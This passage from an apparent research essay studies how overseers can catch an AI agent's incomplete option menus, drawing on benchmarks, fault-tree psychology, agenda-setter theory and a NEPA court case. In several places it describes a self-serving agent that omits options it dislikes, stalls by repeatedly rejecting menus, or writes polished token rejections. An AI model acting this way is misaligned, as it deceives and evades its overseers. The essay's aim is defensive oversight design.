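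Multiplying this limit by the largest possible improvement gives a limit on the expected gain from training another model. If the smallest gap so far is 10 percentage points, the largest possible improvement is 10 points, so after 100 models the expected gain is at most 0.74 points.

Their main theorem is that the search always stops and that, when it does, the expected gain from training one more model is no greater than a threshold the firm chose, with at least the confidence the firm chose. The theorem assumes that chance inflates the apparent performance of the best-looking model at least as much later in the search as earlier. In tests on public data about lending, employment and mortgages, the true gain fell to hundredths of a percent per model after about 60 models. The procedure typically trained tens of models more than necessary, and sometimes more than that.

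The guarantee covers only models that come from one fixed training process. Hays and colleagues say that a full search might also question other choices, such as which variables the firm used. This limitation is serious when the generator is biased. If training has made the storage agent unwilling to suggest deleting its logs, it could produce a thousand menus that all omit that option. An evaluator using the procedure would correctly conclude that asking the agent again is unlikely to help, even though a different generator might suggest deleting the logs immediately.

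Statistical tests have a similar weakness. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* describes a 2026 test that assumes a less discriminatory alternative does not exist and checks whether the data contradict this. If they don't, there may be no such alternative, or too little data to reveal one.

An evaluator can sometimes show that a menu is missing an option without knowing what the option is. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, want to help people who challenge a large model but can't afford to train a better one. They derive a formula for the best achievable balance between accuracy and fairness, fit it to as few as seven small models, and use it to predict what a large model could achieve. So far they have tested this method only on synthetic data. The company could similarly compare itself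 with others. If similar companies with the same software use half as much storage, the agent's menu is probably missing an option.

### Do people notice what is missing?

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied this with diagrams that sort possible causes of failure into branches. Their diagram of why a car might fail to start had seven main branches, including the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and estimated how many belonged under each branch. Another group of mechanics did the same with a version that left out three branches.

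The second group should have moved all the cases from the missing branches to "all other problems", but they moved only half of them. For example, if the missing branches accounted for 40 of the 100 cases, the mechanics would have added only about 20 to "all other problems" and assigned the rest to the visible branches. People who weren't mechanics did much worse.

This makes an "anything else" entry a poor way to complete a menu. The entry reminds people that the menu leaves things out, but they will probably underestimate how much.

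Fischhoff and colleagues also found that people considered a branch more important when the diagram split it into two. So dividing options unevenly can mislead a human evaluator as well as one that uses the Borda rule.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people underestimate "all other problems". People may fail to think of the missing causes (availability), be unsure which branch a cause belongs under (ambiguity), or trust the diagram too much (credibility). The remedy depends on the explanation. If people can't think of missing options, they could write their own list before seeing the menu. If they trust the menu too much, an AI's good track record could make its omissions harder to notice.

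### Do language models notice?

In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 language models a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. A simple program could do this perfectly by comparing the two texts.

The researchers scored each model out of 100, deducting for missing lines it failed to name and for lines it wrongly named. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2, and GPT-4o averaged 42.0. No model scored above 40 on the code. But when the researchers inserted extra lines instead of deleting some, the three models they tested this way scored nearly 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code.

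Fu and colleagues suspect that the models miss deleted lines because their attention mechanism looks up pieces of text, and a deleted line leaves nothing to look up. Marking each gap with a placeholder raised scores by 35.7% on average, but that requires knowing where the gaps are. The models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging if a menu lacks only one option. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do much better on this test.

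Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness in a more realistic task. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, they had models check AI-written notes against transcripts of medical consultations. They made pairs of notes that differed only in one error and tested whether the models scored the flawed note lower. Across eight ways of setting up the check, the models did so 79% to 94% of the time when the error was an added or altered fact, but only 50% to 63% of the time when it was a missing fact, where guessing would give 50%.

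Rewording the instructions or taking a vote among several answers didn't make the checks usable. The checks improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. A single prompt that did this caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the complete ones. A more expensive version with separate steps caught 24.6% and wrongly flagged 2.7%.

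The storage agent's evaluator could similarly list every folder on the servers, then check whether the menu has an option for reducing each one. This would probably reveal that the menu leaves out the logs.

But noticing an option that nobody wrote is usually harder than noticing deleted text. The models in AbsenceBench had the original document, and those that checked medical notes had the transcript. The company might be able to save space by agreeing with customers to keep their data for a shorter time, but the evaluator wouldn't find that option in a list of folders. It would have to think of the option itself, which is the generator's job.

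Language models also seem to be worse at producing a complete list than at judging what belongs on it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models a list of 15 words and asked for all the words that met a rule, such as containing a double letter. The models also judged the same words one at a time. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the smallest model in one family scored 0.60 for judging and 0.26 for listing, and the largest scored 0.77 and 0.48. The models left out words that they would have accepted if asked, even though they had been given every word.

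When the models wrote a short program for the rule instead, they scored about 0.99. Letting GPT-5.1 reason for longer also almost eliminated the gap between judging and listing. Longer reasoning didn't help it write better tests for code, where it had to work out from a description what counted as correct. So if a simple rule defines some of the options, such as "every folder that nobody has opened for a year", a program should list them.

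### Removing a good option on purpose

A company can test its evaluator by taking an old decision where it knows the best option, removing that option from the menu, and recording whether the evaluator objects. The test also has to include some unaltered menus, because otherwise an evaluator that always objects would pass.

Chen and colleagues did something similar by deleting valid answers from answer keys and asking models to review them. The researchers also added wrong answers, which the models detected six to seven times as often as missing ones. Adjusted for false alarms, the detection score was 0.30 for added answers and 0.09 for missing ones, and the second figure could easily be zero. A review like this can leave a list less complete, because the reviewer removes bad entries without restoring good ones.

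People may be better at noticing omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which doctors reviewing medical notes caught planted omissions about as often as objective errors.

Removing something completely can be hard. When Fox and colleagues tried to delete every trace of a fact from a note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. The others often failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere. Similarly, a menu without "delete the logs" might still include "delete all files older than a year", which covers most of the logs, so the evaluator might be right not to object.

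The company also needs a fair number of tests. An evaluator that overlooks the missing option one time in ten would still have about a 4% chance of noticing it in all of 30 tests.

Even a good result may overstate how well the evaluator notices missing options. The test uses options the company already knows about, and options nobody has thought of are probably harder to notice. An evaluator that has seen the old decision may just remember what was on the menu. A self-serving AI could also point out missing ordinary options but stay silent about ones it dislikes, so some tests should remove options it would probably want to avoid.

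The company can also use options it knows are good to test whoever writes the menu. Chen and colleagues had models write sets of tests for computer code, and many of the tests rejected correct programs. They discarded every set that rejected a program they knew was correct. This reduced wrongful rejections from 58–92% to 5% or less, but only 5–39% of the sets survived. The company could similarly reject any menu that lacks an option it knows should be there. This would catch careless generators, but a generator that learned which options the company looks for could include those and leave out others.

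### Estimating omissions from overlap

Suppose one generator finds 12 options, another finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second generator found half of the first one's options. If it finds half of all options, its 10 are half of the total, so there are 20. The general formula multiplies the lengths of the two lists and divides by the overlap: 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together the lists contain 16 different options, so about four are missing.

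Biologists use this method to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, then see how many animals in a second catch have marks. Software engineers have used it to estimate how many defects their inspectors missed.

The method assumes that the generators miss options independently. If there are ten more good options that neither generator would ever suggest, the true total is 30, but the estimate is still 20 because the two lists don't change. If two copies of a model always write the same 12 options, the estimate is 12 × 12 / 12 = 12, so nothing appears to be missing.

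The table covers the same four cases as the earlier examples, with 100 good options and two generators that each miss 30% of them.

| How the generators miss options | Found by at least one | Estimated number missing | Actual number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 91 | 9 | 9 |
| A tenth of misses shared | 89 | 8 | 11 |
| Half of misses shared | 82 | 3 | 18 |
| Some options harder to think of | 87 | 5 | 13 |

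As the generators miss more of the same options, the number of missing options rises but the estimate of that number falls. A company that relied on the estimate would therefore gain confidence in its menu as more options went missing.

Generators with different specialities can make the estimate too high instead. If one looks for ways to delete files and the other for cheaper contracts, their lists will hardly overlap, even if together they cover everything.

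With lists this short, the estimate also depends heavily on what counts as the same option. Finding one more match reduces the estimated total from 20 to about 17, and finding one fewer raises it to 24. Whoever merges the lists can therefore make the menu look more or less complete.

The estimate is still useful as a warning. If two similar generators produce lists that hardly overlap, there are probably many more options to find. But a large overlap is weak evidence that the menu is complete, and the estimate doesn't show whether any missing options would change the verdict.

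### What checking costs

Every check takes time, and the servers may fill up while the company looks for better options. A sensible rule is to keep searching only while the expected gain outweighs the downside of searching longer, which is how Hays and colleagues set their threshold. The company should also limit how often the evaluator can send a menu back. Otherwise, an agent that dislikes every option could repeatedly call the menu incomplete and keep its logs in the meantime.

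False alarms could be a bigger problem. Suppose ten menus out of 100 lack an important option, and the evaluator performs as well as the single prompt that Fox and colleagues tested on medical notes. The evaluator would raise about four correct alarms and six false ones. Of the 90 or so menus it passed, about 7% would still be incomplete, compared with 10% before the check, which is a small improvement given that someone would have to investigate ten alarms.

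Someone can also raise a false alarm by proposing an option that only looks better. Laufer and colleagues point out that a person challenging an algorithm can nearly always construct an alternative that does better on existing data, for example by tailoring it to the people in those data. They argue that a court should ask whether the alternative can reasonably be expected to work on new cases. The company's evaluator should likewise ask for evidence that a supposedly missing option would work before reopening the decision.

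When the check does find more options, a longer menu can lead to worse choices. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which AI agents shopped for customers and other agents represented businesses. Each customer wanted particular dishes and features, such as outdoor seating, at a low price. The researchers measured the value customers got minus what they paid.

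In a market with 100 customers and 300 restaurants, giving agents 100 search results instead of three reduced the customers' total benefit by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few restaurants however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted every restaurant it saw, but contacting more restaurants didn't lead to better choices.

Part of the problem may be that the agents tended to accept the first offer they received. In a separate test, they chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and rarely chose the third. With a longer list, an agent may contact more unsuitable restaurants, and one of those may reply first.

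Bansal and colleagues doubt that longer lists always have this effect. They suggest it may come from these agents' limitations combined with the design of the market. They ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, and all the customers and businesses were artificial. The extra search results included many poor matches, whereas a completeness check should mostly add good options.

The company can avoid some of this risk by collecting all the options before the evaluator sees any of them. In the same experiments, the stronger models showed little preference for the first business listed in search results, but they had trouble when offers arrived one after another.

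## What happened when institutions required decision-makers to consider alternatives?

For decades, Oregon's voters could accept or reject school budgets but not amend them. US federal agencies, by contrast, have had a legal duty since 1970 to study alternatives to their major projects. In both cases, someone with a stake in the decision drew up the options.

### Take it or leave it

An Oregon school district needed its residents' approval to spend more than an amount fixed by law. If residents voted no, spending fell back to that amount. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, model this kind of vote. They call whoever writes the proposal the *agenda setter* and assume the setter wants to spend as much as possible. A school superintendent might want this out of a sincere belief that the schools need the money.

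Suppose the deciding voter wants spending of 50 and rejection brings 30. If she dislikes overspending as much as underspending, she is indifferent between 70 and 30, so the setter can win approval for up to 70. If anyone could propose an amendment, somebody would propose 50, and it would win. (If she minded overspending twice as much as underspending, the setter could get only 60.)

| Spending if voters say no | Spending the setter can secure | Spending with free amendment |
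|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 10 | 90 | 50 |
| 30 | 70 | 50 |
| 45 | 55 | 50 |
| 60 | 60 | 50 |

The voter can't vote for 50. Unlike the principal in models of delegated choice, she also can't commit to a stricter standard in advance, so she accepts anything at least as good as the fallback.

Romer and Rosenthal point out an odd implication of the table: voters can be better off if the setter may spend some money without asking them. If the setter may spend 40 without a vote, the budget is 60, but if all spending needs approval, it is 100. For the same reason, they warn that requiring government programmes' budgets to be justified from zero could increase spending on any programme that legislators are unwilling to lose.

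### How well the model fits Oregon

Oregon was a good place to test this because each district's fallback came from a figure related to its spending in 1916, increased by 6% a year. Current officials couldn't change it, and for many districts it was zero. The model predicts that, among otherwise similar districts, those with a *lower* fallback will spend more.

*If at First You Don't Succeed* (Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal, 1982) examined 111 school districts that voted on budgets in 1971. It estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Districts with a fallback just below that level proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it, after allowing for income, taxes and the number of students per household. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 25%. A district just above the threshold could still threaten its voters with a very poor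 school year, so the difference doesn't measure total overspending.

Voters also seem to have thought the fallback was worse than it was. They acted as if they didn't know about state grants, which averaged $229 per student and would have kept nearly every district above the threshold. All of the state aid went into extra spending rather than lower local taxes. Banks's *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (1990) later extended the model to cases where only the setter knows for certain what will happen if the proposal is rejected. The storage agent may be in that position, since it has better information than anyone about how soon the servers will fill up.

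Other predictions were less accurate. A setter who knew exactly what voters would accept would win every vote narrowly, but only 69 of the 111 districts passed a budget at the first attempt. The model also suggests that a setter who can hold several votes should propose a large budget first and then smaller ones. A state official told Education Week, in *Grades Are Skewed* (1984), that voters tended to reject budgets the first time, forcing districts to trim them. In the 1971 data, though, 16 of the 42 defeated proposals went back to voters unchanged, three went back slightly larger, and only ten were cut by more than 2%.

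Even so, 25 of those 42 districts won the second vote. Ladha and colleagues suggest that as the schools came closer to closing, more supporters turned out and some opponents changed their minds. If so, rejecting a proposal gains little when the proposer can offer it again nearer the deadline. The company could have the same problem with an agent that keeps recommending the same purchase as the disk fills.

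The best evidence comes from a change in Oregon's rules. In May 1987, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Measure 2, Continue School District Property Taxes Amendment (May 1987)*, voters allowed districts to keep levying operating taxes up to the amount last approved. From then until 1990, the fallback was at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal, in *The twilight of the setter*, find that this "safety net" sharply limited setters' ability to use the fallback as a threat. Romer and Rosenthal devised the original theory, but other researchers had already found a similar pattern. Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, report that large Oregon districts used low fallbacks to get more than the median voter wanted.

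In data from 544 New York districts, Romer, Rosenthal and Munley found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximisers, while small ones proposed roughly what the median voter wanted.

A better fallback has a drawback too. If last year's budget was 70, a setter who is guaranteed 70 has no reason to offer 50, and voters can't demand it. But this protection takes fairly little effort and doesn't require anyone to find the missing option. For example, a company with three months of spare storage can refuse a bad recommendation much more easily than one with three hours.

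### What a legislature loses by allowing every amendment

Legislatures can consider a bill under a *closed rule*, which forbids amendments, or an *open rule*, which allows them. In the budget example, an open rule is better for the deciding voter, but it can prevent any stable decision.

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate this with a community deciding whether to replace a bridge. Suppose there are three voters, and the third would rather keep the old bridge than settle for a modest new one:

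| Voter | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cheap bridge | Old bridge | Medium bridge |
| 2 | Medium bridge | Cheap bridge | Old bridge |
| 3 | Old bridge | Medium bridge | Cheap bridge |

Majority votes between these options form a cycle, as they did with the three job candidates, so when amendments are unrestricted, someone can always propose a change that a majority prefers. If a setter can put only one new bridge to a vote, the community reaches a decision and spends less time on it. Romer and Rosenthal count both as advantages of a controlled agenda, though they find the effect on spending troubling.

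An evaluator that scores each option separately can't cycle between options like this, so the company would lose less than a legislature by accepting amendments, and its loss would mostly be time.

Allowing amendments doesn't remove all control over the result, because someone still decides the order and form of the votes. Many theorists had argued that an agenda setter has much less power when voters think ahead instead of voting for whichever option they prefer at each stage. The 1987 article *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* objects that this work assumed a special type of agenda that Congress often doesn't use. When the theory includes the types used in ordinary parliamentary practice, agendas have more influence on the outcome, even when voters think ahead.

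### A reservoir for Marion

The National Environmental Policy Act leaves decisions with federal agencies but requires them to consider alternatives first. Before a major federal action that would significantly affect the environment, the agency must publish an *environmental impact statement* that compares the proposal with alternatives. This duty also covers projects that need a federal permit. The Act doesn't require the agency to choose a particular alternative, so it can still reject a less harmful option that it has properly considered.

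An agency can get around this duty by defining a project's purpose so narrowly that only its preferred option qualifies. The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered this tactic in *Simmons v. United States Army Corps of Engineers* (1997). In 1989 the city of Marion, Illinois, asked the Army Corps of Engineers for permission to dam a creek and create a lake that would supply water to the city and to a neighbouring water district, which had 15,000 rural customers.

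The Corps first tried to avoid a full study. In 1991 it concluded that flooding a square mile and a half of woods, farms and wetlands would have no "significant impact", although it had described the creek as one of the last free-flowing streams in the area. Local landowners and the Sierra Club sued, and a judge cancelled the permit and ordered an impact statement.

The Corps then wrote one, but considered only single sources that could supply both customers. It never explicitly stated that the project's purpose was to supply both from one source, and the lower court had to infer it. Under that definition of the purpose, two smaller projects could not count as an alternative, however cheap or harmless they were. The landowners sued again, pointing out that Marion could connect its treatment plant to an existing pipeline from another lake, only seven miles away, while the proposed reservoir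 was twelve miles from the plant.

The appeals court agreed with them. It held that an agency has to answer three questions in order: what the project is for, which alternatives are reasonable given that purpose, and how closely to examine each one. The purpose here was to supply water to two places, and nobody had shown that the water must come from one lake. The judges thought a single lake might well be best, but the Corps couldn't know that without examining the alternatives. They also rejected the idea that a contract between the city and the water district could rule out other options.

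The Corps argued that it had to accept Marion's definition of the project's purpose, since Marion was going to build the dam. The court replied that an agency must consider ways to achieve an applicant's *general* goal, and should be sceptical of "self-serving statements from a prime beneficiary of the project". It took that phrase from a dissent in a 1991 case at another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, where the majority had taken the opposite view. So whether an agency could let the applicant define the purpose depended partly on which court heard the case.

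### What a court checks, and what happens after an omission

The landowners could object at two stages. The Corps had to hear public comments before it decided, and it received more than a thousand in writing. After the decision, people the project would affect could sue.

The Seventh Circuit described its job as making sure that the Corps followed the required procedures, considered the relevant factors and reached a reasoned decision. A court doesn't choose the best alternative itself. An agency must consider the feasible options, but not every conceivable one. Leaving out even one viable alternative could make the whole statement inadequate, and in this case the court cancelled the permit again.

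By then, eight years had passed since Marion's application, and the city still had no new water supply. The court regretted the delay but blamed those who had refused to consider obvious alternatives. If the Corps had studied separate sources at the start, Marion might have had its water years earlier, whichever option was chosen. But one lawsuit can't show how often such studies change what gets built. The judgment only required the Corps to study the alternatives, and it could still have approved the dam afterward.

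The law has since become more favourable to agencies. In 2023 Congress amended the Act to call for a reasonable range of feasible alternatives that meet the proposal's purpose and need, which makes the wording of the purpose even more important. The amendments also limited most impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects, and set a two-year deadline, which agencies can extend.

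The White House's Council on Environmental Quality had issued the regulations that the *Simmons* court cited, which required agencies to consider "all reasonable alternatives", but they no longer exist. Venable's *CEQ Formally Rescinds Its NEPA Implementing Regulations* (2026) explains that the D.C. Circuit decided in 2024 that the Council lacked authority to make binding rules, and that President Trump ordered it to withdraw them in January 2025. The withdrawal took effect that April under the Council's *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2025), and the Council confirmed it without changes in January 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury, each agency's own procedures are now the main framework.

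In May 2025 the Supreme Court also told judges to defer more to agencies, ruling 8–0 for the agency that had approved an 88-mile railway (ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, 2025). Linklaters' *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA* explains that courts should not micromanage an agency's choice of alternatives if it falls within a "broad zone of reasonableness". Omissions may also have milder consequences than they did for Marion. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* notes that a court that sends a faulty study back for more work need not suspend the project.

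The railway case was about which environmental effects an agency has to study, so it didn't directly decide whether an agency may rule out alternatives by how it defines a project. *Simmons* also relied on the Act itself and an earlier decision of the same court, as well as the regulations. Still, an agency that did today what the Corps did in the 1990s would probably have a better chance of winning.

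### What carries over to an AI agent

The Marion case shows that someone can skew a menu before writing any options, by how they describe the task. If the storage agent describes its task as "buy enough storage for next year's backups", deleting the logs isn't a candidate. An independent generator or an opponent given that description would probably leave it out too. So the company should write the purpose itself and, for each condition in it, ask what would go wrong if an option didn't meet it. The requirement for a single lake would have failed that test.

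It is not obvious how broadly to state a goal. "Free up space" could become "spend less on computing" and then "run the company better", and each step would add more options to compare. Some narrow conditions are also legitimate, such as a legal order to keep the logs.

The outcome in Marion depended on outside objectors. They stood to lose their land, so they didn't need a reward for finding the pipeline. They lived nearby, could read the Corps's study, and had the right to sue. Nobody is in that position when an agent writes a menu of options for a company's servers. Customers whose data might disappear never see the menu, and probably couldn't tell which options were missing if they did. To get a similar check, the company would have to show the menu to people with something to lose and give them some power to delay the decision.

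Objectors don't have to be impartial to be useful. The landowners wanted to stop the dam rather than find Marion the cheapest water, but anyone could check whether the pipeline existed. Their objections also came in time, because Marion hadn't built anything yet. A right to object does little good unless the agent has to wait before doing anything irreversible, such as deleting a backup that a court can't restore.

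The legal duty doesn't depend on motive. The Seventh Circuit presumed that the Corps's omission was inadvertent and cancelled the permit anyway. A company could likewise reject an incomplete menu without working out whether the agent was careless, biased or scheming.

The duty to consider alternatives is less effective when an agency lists token alternatives only to reject them. Marion claimed that the Corps had considered separate sources, but the court found only statements that two projects would cost more than one, with no figures or concrete proposals. An agency that added some figures would be harder to catch, especially now that courts defer more to agencies.

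An AI could do this much more easily than the Corps. Officials have to spend time and money to produce a convincing study of an option they dislike, and at that point they may as well consider it. A language model can write fifty detailed rejections in a few minutes, and the biased model that Howe and Carroll trained also gave plausible reasons for its choices. A long, polished rejection is therefore poor evidence that the AI seriously considered the option. The company would learn more by picking a few rejected options at random and checking the agent's claims about them, such as how long compressing the logs would take.
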